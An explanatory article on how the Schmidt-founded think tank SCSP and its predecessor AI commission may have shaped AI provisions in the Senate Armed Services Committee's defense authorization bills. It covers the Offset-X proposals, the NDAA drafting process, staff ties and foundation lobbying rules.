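# The Special Competitive Studies Project's influence on Senate Armed Services AI legislation

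## SCSP, its predecessor and the annual defense bill

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is a private think tank in Arlington, Virginia, that recommends how the United States should use artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies to stay ahead of its rivals, especially China. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, founded it in October 2021. Much of its advice concerns the armed forces, and Congress makes most of its law for the armed forces through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), a yearly bill that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee drafts the Senate's version.

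It is hard to establish how far SCSP has shaped what the Senate Armed Services Committee writes about AI, because a think tank's report and a law can agree without one having caused the other. Sometimes a senator credits an organization by name. Sometimes a provision follows an organization's text without credit, but so closely in its wording or in some unusual detail that coincidence looks unlikely. General agreement between the two is weak evidence, since many people in Washington want the Pentagon to adopt AI faster.

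### A federal commission and its private successor

SCSP grew out of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary federal body that Schmidt also chaired. Congress created the Commission in 2018 through the defense bill for fiscal year (FY) 2019. Each US fiscal year starts on October 1 of the previous calendar year. Members of Congress chose most of the 15 commissioners, and the chairman and ranking member of the Senate Armed Services Committee each chose one. The Commission's job was to advise the president and Congress on what national security required of AI. It delivered an interim report in November 2019, batches of recommendations during 2020 and a final report in March 2021, and Congress wrote a number of its recommendations into law. It closed on October 1, 2021.

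Schmidt announced SCSP four days later. Much of the Commission's staff moved with him, including its executive director, Ylli Bajraktari. SCSP was modeled on the Special Studies Project, a Rockefeller-funded effort led by Henry Kissinger in the 1950s. According to its *About* page, SCSP's mission is to "make recommendations to strengthen America's long-term competitiveness" as AI and other technologies change the country's security, economy and society. SCSP treats the years up to 2030 as the critical period.

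Schmidt is the chair and Bajraktari the president and chief executive, according to SCSP. Below them, SCSP's *Who We Are* page listed 44 staff in August 2026, up from about 30 at the end of 2023. Four of the 44 work on government affairs, and one of those four used to work for the committee itself. The board of advisors has four members:

- Michèle Flournoy, a former head of policy at the Pentagon;
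- Nadia Schadlow, a former deputy national security adviser;
- Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, who was the Commission's vice chair;
- Mac Thornberry, a Republican who chaired the House Armed Services Committee.

SCSP calls itself a non-partisan, non-profit project. It is a subsidiary of the Schmidt family's private foundation, whose finances appear in ProPublica's *The Eric And Wendy Schmidt Fund For Strategic Innovation*. Under section 4945 of the tax code, private foundations owe a federal tax on money they spend trying to influence legislation, but the code exempts nonpartisan research and technical advice that a committee has requested in writing. A think tank inside a foundation therefore has good reason to publish reports and answer committees' questions, and to avoid open lobbying.

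The people and many of the ideas carried over from the Commission to SCSP, but the legal standing did not. Congress had set up the Commission and was owed its reports. After the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, sued, a federal court held in December 2019 that the Commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, and in June 2020 that it had to hold open meetings and provide records. SCSP has no such duties. Congress appoints nobody to it and has no claim on its work, and the committee is free to ignore anything it publishes. If SCSP sends a memo to the committee's staff, neither side has to disclose it. Schmidt testified before a House panel in March 2023 as an invited witness, and the biography from SCSP (2023) gave his title as SCSP chair.

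The difference also matters for assigning credit. SCSP cannot be credited with a Commission recommendation that Congress enacted in 2020, because SCSP did not yet exist. Credit is harder to assign for ideas that the Commission proposed first, SCSP repeated, and Congress enacted after 2021.

### How a provision gets into the bill

Thornberry (2021), in *The National Defense Authorization Act*, described, as a former chairman, how the bill is made, mostly in the House. He sits on SCSP's board, though nothing in his account depends on that. He wrote that the administration sends its budget request and proposals for legislation, and that committee members and their professional staff add other provisions. Those provisions come out of hearings, trips to bases and factories, meetings, briefings and leftover business from the year before.

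An outside idea can enter through either source. SCSP might persuade the Pentagon, which then asks Congress for the provision, and the committee could adopt the idea without knowing it came from SCSP. The more direct way is through a senator, who can introduce a separate bill and press the committee to absorb it, or send the committee a request. Advocacy groups plan around these requests. With Honor Action (2026), a group that works with veterans in Congress, wrote to its Senate allies and the committee's members on March 27, 2026, asking them to include 20 provisions in their submissions for the FY2027 bill. The first provision on the list was already a bill in both chambers. The letter went out a week before President Trump submitted his budget documents on April 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's status report, *FY2027 NDAA*. With Honor chose to post its letter, but many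 similar requests are presumably never published.

The next step is the markup, where members amend and vote on a draft. The Senate committee has seven subcommittees, and military AI fits best under two of them, Cybersecurity and Emerging Threats and Capabilities. Each subcommittee's chair proposes a draft, and members vote on changes to it. The full committee then considers all the drafts together, along with another covering cross-cutting matters such as acquisition. Much of this process is public in the House, where Thornberry reported open full-committee markups lasting 12 to 20 hours, with 420 amendments filed for the FY2019 bill alone.

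The Senate committee holds its full markup, and most subcommittee markups, in closed session, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process explains. It also usually reports the result as an "original bill", meaning that nobody has formally introduced the text before. Influence is therefore harder to trace at this stage than at any other. Suppose SCSP gave a staff member a page of draft language. The staff member might put it in the subcommittee chair's draft, a senator might offer it as an amendment, or the staff might throw it away and write something similar for their own reasons. In all three cases, the public would see a numbered section with no sponsor's name and no earlier version to compare.

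The committee publishes a report alongside its bill, with a summary of each section, most of the roll-call votes and any additional views from members. The committee can also use the report to direct a named official to do something by a set date, such as briefing members on a program. Report language is not law, but agencies generally treat it as a mandate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the bill. The full Senate does not amend it. For a think tank, this looks like the easiest win available, because a sentence or two can make a Pentagon office respond without a floor fight. Searches that cover only the statute can miss this language.

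Any senator can propose an amendment on the Senate floor, so at this stage an outside group doesn't need a supporter on the committee. The Senate has sometimes considered more than 100 amendments to a single defense bill, but it debates few of them individually. The bill's leaders collect amendments that both parties can accept into a manager's package and add them to the bill together. The FY2025 package held 93, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2025 NDAA* (2025). Floor amendments have numbers and named sponsors, which makes them easier to trace than anything in the markup, but the bargaining over which ones get into the package is private.

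The FY2026 bill shows how the Senate's text can come to differ from the committee's. In September 2025 the committee's chairman, Roger Wicker, offered a replacement for the whole bill, consisting of the committee's text and additional provisions. The Senate considered dozens of amendments to it and passed the result on October 9 by 77 to 20, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. A provision in the Senate-passed version may therefore never have gone through markup, so one has to check the committee-reported bill before crediting the committee with it.

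The House passes its own bill, and the two chambers must then agree on a single text. Staff from the two armed services committees compare the bills, settle the minor differences and refer the rest to members. A modest AI provision, such as a requirement for a study, could easily be among the minor ones. In 2021, Thornberry described a conference committee that met in public. Since then the chambers have mostly gone without one, setting none up for FY2022, FY2023, FY2025 or FY2026. For FY2026, the leaders of the two committees negotiated the final text and released it on December 8, 2025, as an amendment to an unrelated bill. An outside group can still argue for keeping or removing a provision at this stage, and the public would see hardly any of that.

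The explanatory statement that the negotiators publish with the final text usually gives the House or Senate section that each provision came from and lists the provisions they left out. The origin matters because an AI provision in the enacted law may have come from the House. Such a provision is poor evidence of influence on the Senate committee, even if it matches an SCSP proposal word for word.

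Both chambers then vote on the agreed text and the president signs it. The NDAA only authorizes spending. The money comes through separate appropriations bills, so a program SCSP wanted can become law and still have no funds.

### Why AI law travels in the defense bill

SCSP's interests go well beyond the military, but anyone who wants Congress to legislate on AI ends up looking at the defense bill, most obviously because it passes every year. FY2025 was the 64th year in a row with an enacted defense authorization, a record few other bills approach. Thornberry called the NDAA a "sturdy ox" that pulls other people's legislative baggage. By his figures, House members filed more floor amendments as other chances to legislate became scarcer, from 355 for the FY2016 bill to 752 for the FY2021 bill.

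The annual defense bill has also included civilian AI policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* notes that the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which among other things added a definition of AI to federal law, is Division E of the FY2021 NDAA. In 2023, when AI was widely discussed in Washington, the NDAA was Congress's only successful effort to make new AI policy, according to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023).

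In *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, Narayanan and Rathinam (2025) analyzed 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025 and found that most came from defense authorization acts. AGORA, the Georgetown-run database they used, files the AI sections of a defense bill as separate entries, so one NDAA can supply dozens of these "laws", many of which are small provisions.

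Counting AI provisions requires judgment. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) found nearly two dozen AI-related provisions in the FY2026 act, while the Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA AI governance tracker roundup 4* counted 37 AI-related sections in the same law. Claims that a certain share of a bill's AI provisions matches a think tank's recommendations therefore call for caution, because the share depends heavily on which provisions are included in the total.

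Not every AI proposal makes it into the NDAA. Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024) reported that few of the AI measures lawmakers wanted in the FY2025 bill survived negotiations, and that a separate AI package, which House Speaker Mike Johnson and then-Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer were trying to attach to must-pass legislation, had failed. A year later, negotiators dropped an attempt to override state AI laws shortly before the FY2026 bill passed. Congress can also legislate on AI outside the NDAA. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* records the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, a standalone law that criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made fakes.

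Still, anyone with an AI proposal has a strong incentive to attach it to the defense bill. Basumallik and colleagues expected the FY2027 bill to attract perhaps more AI proposals than the previous year's bill, because few other bills would be available in a midterm election year. When companies, advocacy groups, Pentagon offices and several think tanks all target the same bill in the same months, many of their proposals will resemble each other, and some will resemble what the committee would have written anyway.

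## What SCSP has proposed for military AI

SCSP set out its military strategy, Offset-X, in the autumn of 2022 and turned it into a design for the armed forces in May 2023. It sent a shorter list of requests to President Trump in January 2025 and revised the whole strategy that September. In the early reports, SCSP mostly asked the Pentagon to change how it works, but in the later documents it also asked for new money and new organizations, which fall more within Congress's role.

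### The first Offset-X

SCSP released its first report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), on September 12, 2022, partly to bring issues to the attention of Congress and the administration in time to improve the US position by 2025. SCSP introduced Offset-X in the defense chapter, *The Future of Conflict and the New Requirements of Defense*, and published a longer report under the chapter's title in October (2022). In both, it wrote that Offset-X "should form the framework for the next National Defense Authorization Act". In its announcement, *SCSP's Defense Panel Releases Interim Panel Report*, SCSP asked the Pentagon and Congress to start with the FY2024 budget cycle, so the FY2024 bill is the first that SCSP was clearly trying to influence.

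An offset strategy uses technology to cancel out an opponent's strengths, usually its numbers. The United States relied on nuclear weapons against the larger Soviet army early in the Cold War, and later on stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons. Robert Work, an SCSP board member, promoted a third offset while at the Pentagon, according to Breaking Defense. SCSP called its own strategy "Offset-X" rather than a "fourth" offset to signal that its list was partial and would need revising.

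SCSP's starting point was that China's military plans to win by breaking the sensors, networks and supply lines that US forces depend on. It proposed ten initiatives in response:

1. Spread forces out in small, connected units that can make their own decisions.
2. Lead the world in combining people and machines.
3. Write and update software, including AI models, faster than any adversary.
4. Make sensors, communications, weapons and supply lines harder to knock out.
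5. Help people in authoritarian countries get around censorship.
6. Disrupt enemy command systems.
7. Take industrial capacity and new technology into account in war plans.
8. Make allied forces and equipment work with American ones.
9. Build a new partnership between government, industry, universities, investors and civil society.
10. Develop ways to defeat enemy AI and autonomous systems.

Most of the detailed AI proposals fall under the second and third. SCSP split the second into human-machine collaboration and human-machine teaming. In collaboration, software helps people think, for example by sorting intelligence or suggesting plans. In teaming, people and uncrewed machines carry out missions together, and the machines take on more of the danger. SCSP wanted both in daily use across the armed forces by 2030 and proposed deadlines for particular offices. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced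 research agency, would develop collaboration tools that units could use by 2027. The Strategic Capabilities Office and similar offices in the services would have the first teaming systems working by 2025.

SCSP recommended that the Pentagon take five steps on software: finish a shared system of cloud computing, data and development tools; create military careers for programmers and AI engineers; let front-line units write software for their own equipment; speed up "authorization to operate", the security approval software needs before it can run on military networks; and measure the results. Several of these ideas were older than SCSP. It credited the shared system to the Commission and cited 2019 work on secure, rapid software development by the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel.

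The Pentagon could have done nearly all of this without a new law. For instance, SCSP proposed changing war planning by amending a departmental instruction. One proposal that probably did need a law would have let military commands reinvest their savings from human-machine teaming, because Congress provides money for stated purposes. The idea that Offset-X should frame the next NDAA is odd given how little of the strategy needed legislation. SCSP left the committee to work out which parts did.

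### The 2023 force design

*Offset-X* (Lynch, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes the armed forces that SCSP wanted the strategy to produce. It lists nine characteristics of those forces and 39 actions tied to them, 27 for the near term and 12 for the medium term.

The first characteristic was distributed operations. Lynch and colleagues used the war in Ukraine to argue that large formations have become very hard to hide. They wanted small units drawn from more than one service, with their own intelligence, weapons and supplies, and AI tools to help them decide what to do when they lose contact with headquarters. They also proposed including communications failures in large exercises so that units would get used to making decisions locally.

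For human-machine teaming, SCSP also proposed competitions between uncrewed and traditional systems, modeled on DARPA trials in which AI agents fought an experienced F-16 pilot in simulated dogfights. For software advantage, it proposed that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the military's network, issue security approvals that other agencies could adopt without repeating the work. It also wanted different levels of security requirements, whereas the existing process held all software to the highest level.

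SCSP also proposed that the Pentagon buy large numbers of a low-cost Collaborative Combat Aircraft, a drone that flies with crewed fighters, and set up an office to coordinate work against enemy autonomous systems. It also proposed requiring one- to three-star generals and admirals to take a one- or two-week course on emerging technology.

None of the 39 action headings mentions Congress, although Lynch and colleagues ended by calling on the Pentagon, the services and Congress to combine their efforts. The committee could still have used some of the actions, since Congress can order the Pentagon to do things that the Pentagon already has the power to do. A compulsory course or a new office fits easily into a bill, and a briefing on software approvals fits into report language. Legislating for how a unit makes decisions under fire is much harder, and a good deal of the proposal on distributed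 operations dealt with matters like this.

### Requests to a new president

In 2024 SCSP's advisers wrote discussion papers for its defense working group. *The Character of Future War to 2030*, by two retired generals, Hinote and Ryan (2024), carries a notice that the views are the authors' own and not necessarily SCSP's. A bill that matched one of these papers would match the views of an SCSP adviser, and only loosely those of SCSP.

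SCSP's own next requests were shorter and bolder. In January 2025 it addressed a *Memorandum for President Trump on the Defense Transition* to the White House, asking for a new National Security Act, the first since 1947. The defense part of the act, together with the defense secretary's own plans, would cover six objectives:

- a Joint Warfare and Innovation Command;
- a dedicated innovation budget, starting at 1% of the Pentagon's total;
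- US leadership in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that equals or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks;
- new organizations for digital warfare;
- a defense industry able to build new technology quickly and in quantity;
- faster transfers of technology to allies.

On AGI, SCSP wanted the Pentagon to bring together the American companies building the most advanced models, help them overcome obstacles, and protect their facilities, staff and intellectual property. In return, the companies would help the government adopt AI, be careful about what they shared with non-allied countries, and help find weaknesses in adversaries' AI. SCSP warned that by 2030 the US military might be only the fourth most powerful entity in the country, behind three AI developers. The Pentagon could start most of this on its own, though protecting private companies on any scale would probably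 require money and perhaps new legal powers.

A separate *AGI Memo* (2025) from the same month went beyond defense. In it, SCSP compared the American and Chinese paths to AGI by current technology, national ambition and infrastructure. In the notes to a podcast episode about the memo, *AGI with PJ Maykish*, SCSP described its request as "moonshot" programs modeled on the Apollo program, the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed. The memo was for the president-elect's transition team, so the request went first to the executive branch, but Congress would also need to fund programs of that size.

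### Offset-X Evolved

*Offset-X Evolved* (Lyons, Ryseff et al., 2025) opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2027 that the United States loses. It then proposes a new concept for how the services should fight together, built on sensing, AI and autonomy.

Many sensors, from satellites to undersea microphones, would collect data and pass it over a network that can reroute around damage. AI would combine the data, pick out threats and recommend a response. Many cheap autonomous machines would then carry out much of the attack. In one example, missiles threaten a carrier group and an Army air-defense battery at the same time. An AI system ranks the threats and proposes a combined response by ships, aircraft and ground units. Commanders approve or adjust it, and the forces act almost immediately. Lyons and colleagues also anticipated swarms that cooperate with little direct human control. In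 2022, SCSP had said that Offset-X made no recommendations on lethal autonomous weapons.

They asked for two changes to spending. The first was the innovation budget from the January memo, now "at least" 1% of the department's total. The secretary would control it in close coordination with the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and could start projects outside the yearly budget cycle. The Pentagon requested about $850 billion for FY2025, so 1% would have been roughly $8.5 billion, compared with the $1.8 billion it requested for AI. The second was a rule that each service spend at least 20% of its procurement budget on "evolving technologies", which improve quickly and soon go out of date. Lyons and colleagues argued that promising systems are often dropped after the research stage because established weapons take up the procurement money, and that private investors need to see reliable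 government purchases. The 20% rule would move far more money than the innovation budget, though the amount would depend heavily on what counted as evolving.

The new organizations also came from the January memo. The Joint Warfare and Innovation Command would develop ways of fighting, help design the future force and guide the purchase of new technology. Lyons and colleagues described this work as scattered across the department and offered the command as "one potential model". The Digital Warfare Corps would recruit and train specialists, and a US Digital Command would direct them in operations. In the memo, SCSP defined the field of both digital organizations as cyber, electronic, information, AI and "cognitive" warfare (influencing how people think). It also asked for a Digital Service Academy, an idea it traced to the Commission.

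Existing law, and not only the person SCSP addressed, determines who can carry out each proposal.

| Proposal | SCSP's latest version here | Who would have to act |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed operations, human-machine teaming, faster software | 2025 | The Pentagon; Congress could require specific steps |
| Innovation budget of at least 1% | 2025 | Appropriators, for both the money and the flexibility; the NDAA could authorize the fund |
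| 20% of each service's procurement | 2025 | The secretary, in the budget request; then Congress, above all the appropriators |
| Joint Warfare and Innovation Command | 2025 | The president; Congress for funds and any new legal powers |
| Digital Warfare Corps | 2025 | Congress, if it is a separate service; otherwise mainly the Pentagon |
| US Digital Command | 2025 | The president for a wider mission; Congress to rewrite Cyber Command's statute |
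| Digital Service Academy | January 2025 | Congress, for the law and the money |
| Support and protection for AGI developers | January 2025 | The Pentagon at first; Congress for larger programs |

The president can create combatant commands, the headquarters that direct military operations, under existing law, though Congress has sometimes established one by statute, as it did with Cyber Command in the FY2017 defense bill. A new armed service requires a law, and Congress created the Space Force through the FY2020 bill. SCSP suggested adding digital missions to the separate Cyber Force that Congress was already considering, which makes the Digital Warfare Corps one of its more natural requests for the committee. The innovation budget is a harder request, because appropriators would have to let the secretary start projects they had not individually approved.

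### SCSP's account of progress since 2022

In Annex A of *Offset-X Evolved*, Lyons and colleagues reviewed three of the original themes. On distributed operations, they found that every service had adopted a suitable concept but that progress was "far too slow and uneven". The main program for linking the services' sensors and weapons still lacked a framework for tracking investments against goals. Several of their examples predate Offset-X: the Army's concept dates from 2018, the linking program from 2019 and a Marine Corps concept from 2021. SCSP cannot have started these efforts, although they show the services moving in the direction it favored.

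Each military service intended to field mixed human-machine units within ten years. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps had used AI to find and engage targets with about 1% of the usual staff, but Lyons and colleagues wrote that such uses remained largely confined to isolated units. They did not revisit SCSP's 2025 deadline for the first human-machine teaming systems.

Only 82 Pentagon programs adopted a faster process for buying software between its introduction in 2020 and March 2025, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its wider use. Slow security approvals, which SCSP had wanted to fix in 2022, were still listed as an obstacle. Throughout the annex, Lyons and colleagues attributed progress to the services and the Pentagon's leaders, not to any defense bill.

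### Arguments over the strategy

Some of the support for Offset-X comes from people who worked on it. Mark Montgomery, who presented it favorably in National Defense Magazine's *Emerging 'Offset-X' Strategy Addresses Chinese Threat* (2023), advised on the 2022 report. SCSP wrote in that report that the military would need a lot of prototyping, experiments and wargames to find out whether particular technologies worked. For the 2025 version, it drew on visits to Ukraine, tabletop exercises and the views of more than 100 officials. These are useful sources of ideas, but they don't test the strategy.

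Advocates of a more restrained foreign policy argue that the United States has spent too much on other countries' security and should concentrate on its own debt, infrastructure and defense. Lyons and colleagues accepted these concerns as legitimate but replied that withdrawal would weaken deterrence, leave openings for rivals, let threats grow and put supply chains at risk. The disagreement is mostly about what the United States should defend, and better military AI would not settle it.

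An offset needs an advantage the other side can't easily copy, and cheap drones may not provide one. Lyons and colleagues called China the leading producer and exporter of drones, and they wrote that many innovations no longer give a lasting lead. They argued that the United States should adapt faster, work with allies and keep enough spare manufacturing capacity to replace losses. The strategy therefore depends heavily on factories, yet they wrote that Beijing would be right to think the United States lacks the industrial depth for a long or intense war.

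It is also unclear how much control people would keep. If AI proposes a combined attack in seconds, a commander who approves it may have no real chance to check it. SCSP answered that people would set the strategy and intent, and would train with the systems until they knew how to supervise them. Training may teach a commander when to distrust a system, but it doesn't provide more time to examine a particular plan. SCSP also seemed impatient with this kind of worry. In the January memo, it complained that the Pentagon often focused more on risks and "man-on-the-loop dilemmas" than on opportunities.

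Lyons and colleagues wanted large numbers of autonomous vehicles to operate continuously near Chinese forces, partly so that engineers and commanders could learn from the contact. They acknowledged that this would raise the risk of accidents and miscalculation, but judged that the benefits were worth the risk. Whether they were right depends largely on how China would respond to a permanent fleet of American drones nearby.

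## Why SCSP is thought to have influence: the Commission's record, people and money

Much of SCSP's reputation in Washington comes from the Commission's success with the defense bill in 2020 and 2021. The Commission's senior staff then went to work for SCSP, and Schmidt's foundation funds the project. These are good reasons to expect some influence, but most of the evidence concerns the House or Congress as a whole rather than the Senate Armed Services Committee.

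### The Commission's record

The Commission (NSCAI) published recommendations every quarter rather than waiting for its final report in March 2021, partly because of the 2020 deadlines for authorizing and funding defense programs. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) included a funding table and an appendix of draft legislative language, so a committee aide who liked a proposal could start from text already written. The Commission also wrote its July memo with the legislative calendar in mind and divided it into parts that could each stand alone.

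In September 2020, Schmidt, Work and colleagues told a House Armed Services subcommittee that they had made over 80 recommendations so far and had decided to issue them during the year "in coordination with" both armed services committees (*Joint Written Testimony*, 2020). This is good evidence that the Senate committee was in touch with the Commission, although it comes from the Commission and doesn't show who suggested what. Schmidt and his colleagues also pointed out provisions in the pending FY2021 bills that matched what they wanted.

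| What the Commission wanted | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| More AI research and technical standards | National AI Initiative Act | Floor amendment |
| Shared computing and data for AI researchers | Task force to plan it | None cited |
| A senior Pentagon committee on emerging technology | Yes, but without the intelligence agencies | None cited |
| The Pentagon's AI center to report to the secretary or deputy secretary | Yes | None cited |
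| A three-star officer to lead the AI center | None cited | Support in the committee's report |
| A national microelectronics strategy | Yes, and closer to the Commission's version | Yes |
| Federal support for chip manufacturing | Yes | Floor amendment |

The House bill followed the Commission more closely than the Senate bill did. Two of the four Senate matches were floor amendments, which are poor evidence of what the committee wanted. The other two are the microelectronics strategy and the sentence or two about a three-star officer. Schmidt and colleagues were speaking to House members whose help they had just acknowledged, so they may have given the Senate less attention than it deserved. Still, the Commission's documented effect on the Senate committee's own text looks modest compared with its record in Congress overall.

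Congress enacted the National AI Initiative Act as part of the FY2021 law and made the AI center's director report to the deputy secretary. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (The Batch, 2021) reports that Tara Rigler, a former Commission spokesperson, said lawmakers had put 19 of the Commission's recommendations into the law. These included testing recruits' computational thinking, training human resources departments to develop AI talent, and funding civilian AI research. Rigler is now SCSP's vice president for communications, so she has some interest in a high count. Her figure also covers the whole law, including any provisions that came from the House.

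The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a federal commission on cybersecurity, did better with the same law. Congress was set to adopt 25 of its 52 legislative recommendations, according to FDD (2020), a Washington think tank. FDD put the usual rate of full adoption at about 31% for commissions that Congress had not created in response to a disaster. The AI Commission's 19 out of more than 80 is less than a quarter, but comparing these rates is unfair to the AI Commission because some of its recommendations were for government departments and needed no law. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission also had sitting lawmakers among its members, including Representative James Langevin, who could press for its proposals from inside Congress.

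For the FY2022 bill, the Commission had a complete final report and six months left to promote it. Bajraktari said the commissioners would focus on getting specific proposals into the next NDAA, according to Defense Daily's *NSCAI To Spend Next Six Months Helping Implement Recommendations From Final Report*.

In CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a collection of comments from another Washington think tank, Megan Lamberth wrote that several of the Commission's recommendations had made it into the law, including new AI investment, career paths for digital specialists and a pilot program for buying technology quickly. Ryan Johnson also cited a new Digital Talent Recruiting Officer at the Pentagon. Rita Konaev noted a requirement to update Congress on efforts to carry out the Commission's recommendations. That requirement is stronger evidence of influence than any similarity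 of wording, because Congress was asking directly about the Commission's work.

Lamberth had wanted more on recruitment and on infrastructure for AI research. Johnson regretted that there was little discussion of a Digital Service Academy, which SCSP was still requesting three years later. The Commission's backing had not been enough to get the academy approved, and SCSP inherited unfinished proposals like this one along with the Commission's successes.

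### From the Commission to SCSP

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the group that had sued the Commission for its records, called SCSP a "privatized version of the AI Commission". The two staff lists largely support EPIC's description. In its *Final Report*, the Commission named five executive staff, and all five took senior posts at SCSP:

| Person | At the Commission | At SCSP |
|---|---|---|
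| Ylli Bajraktari | Executive director | President and chief executive |
| Michael Gable | Chief of staff | Chief operating officer |
| Angela Ponmakha | Director of operations | Chief of staff |
| Michael Lueptow | General counsel | Legal director |
| Tara Rigler | Director of strategy, communications and engagements | Vice president, communications |

The Commission's two legislative affairs specialists, Brandon McKee and Jenilee Keefe Singer, are both senior directors of government affairs at SCSP. Keefe Singer has also worked at the Commerce Department and on the staffs of the House Appropriations and Senate Commerce committees. Of the 44 staff on SCSP's August 2026 page, 13 also appear on the Commission's list, one of them as an intern. Justin Lynch, the lead author of SCSP's 2023 force design, had been on the Commission's research staff. At least six of the 15 commissioners have also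 had a role at SCSP. They include Schmidt, Work and four people SCSP names as current or former expert advisers: Mignon Clyburn, José-Marie Griffiths, Eric Horvitz and Andrew Moore.

These people knew which committee aides handled AI, when to approach them and how to turn a recommendation into bill text, and they still had that knowledge after the Commission ended in October 2021. SCSP also encourages people to associate it with the Commission. SCSP's *What We Do* presents the Commission as the start of work that SCSP has since extended to other technologies and to matters beyond national security.

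SCSP did not inherit the Commission's official position. When McKee called the committee in 2020, he represented a body that Congress had created. A committee aide might well have taken his call in 2022 too, but out of respect for him or interest in the idea. Personal ties also weaken as committee staff leave, so the Commission's network probably helped SCSP more with the FY2023 bill than with the FY2027 one.

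SCSP has built some standing of its own through events. Speakers at its 2022 technology summit included Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi. In April 2025 it hosted a summit jointly with the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created in the FY2022 law. Martijn Rasser, who was then at CNAS and later joined SCSP, wrote that the biotechnology commission's duties mirrored those of the "successful" AI Commission. Senior officials evidently think SCSP's events are worth attending, which gives its staff chances to make their case, but their attendance doesn't show that SCSP's proposals get into bills.

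### Links with the Senate committee

Natalie Nicolas, SCSP's director of government affairs, used to work for the Senate Armed Services Committee under Senators John McCain and Jim Inhofe. She supported the Emerging Threats and Capabilities Subcommittee, one of the two subcommittees whose work best fits military AI. SCSP gives no dates for the job, so it is unclear whether she went straight to SCSP afterward. Ananmay Agarwal, an associate director for defense at SCSP, came from a defense lobbying firm, where he specialized in how Congress authorizes and funds defense programs.

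Mark Montgomery, who advised on Offset-X, was reportedly the committee's policy director under McCain. SCSP names him among its expert advisers but does not say who on that list is still active.

There is no documented direct move between SCSP and the committee's staff. SCSP's staff page lists only current staff, so it would not show anyone who had left for the committee. SCSP clearly has people who understand how the committee works, which would help it write a usable proposal and send it to the right person at the right time, whether or not anyone at the committee owed it a favor.

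The best-known former lawmakers around SCSP come from the House. Mac Thornberry, a member of SCSP's board, was the senior Republican on the House Armed Services Committee during work on the FY2021 bill, which the House named after him. Langevin, whom SCSP lists as an expert adviser, chaired the subcommittee where Schmidt and his colleagues testified in September 2020. They thanked him and Elise Stefanik, the subcommittee's senior Republican, for advancing the Commission's recommendations, especially on the workforce. House members and the negotiators who settle the final bill would presumably still listen to Thornberry and Langevin. Neither served on the Senate committee, so their careers are weak evidence of who has influence at its markup.

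Testimony is a more public way to reach the committee. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Emerging Technologies and Their Impact on National Security* (2021) is the record of a hearing held on February 23, 2021, six days before the Commission published its final report. Schmidt reportedly testified there as the Commission's chairman. In March 2023 he testified as SCSP's chair, but to a House oversight subcommittee. SCSP's staff biographies mention no testimony to the Senate committee, though short biographies often omit such things.

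### Money and the lobbying rules

SCSP has a wealthy backer, but its own budget is hard to establish. EPIC names the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation as its funder. Deep Tech Week's *Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP)* also names the Fund, but describes SCSP as a subsidiary of a related body, the Eric & Wendy Schmidt Operating Foundation. If the tax authorities treat SCSP as part of the Foundation, it would normally file no separate return. The Foundation's total spending also covers other projects, so that figure would greatly overstate what Schmidt spends on SCSP. SCSP's 44 staff and regular summits suggest a substantial budget.

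Schmidt's other work could also have affected military AI policy without SCSP's involvement. In 2017 he co-founded Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic initiative that backs promising people, and he also chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board.

The section 4945 tax on a private foundation's lobbying starts at 20% of the money spent. A manager who knowingly approved the spending can owe 5%, up to a cap. If the foundation does not correct the problem in time, it owes a further 100%. An ordinary public charity, by contrast, can do a limited amount of lobbying without penalty. A private foundation that wants to affect a defense bill therefore depends heavily on the exceptions to this tax.

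Under the exception for nonpartisan research, a study may still reach a firm conclusion about a bill, as long as it sets out the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to form their own opinion. The foundation must also make the study available to more than one side of the debate. SCSP can therefore publish a report arguing for an innovation budget and give copies to senators of both parties. If an SCSP employee emailed an aide asking for the budget to go into the bill, that would probably count as lobbying.

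The exception for technical advice lets SCSP work more closely on a bill. It requires a written request from a committee, subcommittee or other government body, so a letter from one senator acting alone is not enough. The answer must be available to every member of the body that asked. SCSP could then explain how to word a provision on software approvals, and recommend a particular version if the request called for recommendations.

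A written request from the Senate committee would be much better evidence of influence than a former aide's biography. It would show that the committee wanted SCSP's help on a particular subject, and its date would show whether the request came before the provision. Committees generally don't have to publish these letters.

The tax doesn't apply to advice to the Pentagon about decisions that the Pentagon can make itself, which covers most of the first Offset-X.

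### Schmidt's investments

In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt had invested in AI start-ups while chairing the Commission and had not publicly disclosed the investments. According to a copy of the report on Newsio, the start-ups included Beacon, which uses AI in software for freight shippers, and Schmidt made a handful of the investments directly. A critic in the report called this "absolutely" a conflict of interest. The concern is understandable because the Commission was urging the government to spend far more on AI, and its chairman stood to gain if AI companies grew.

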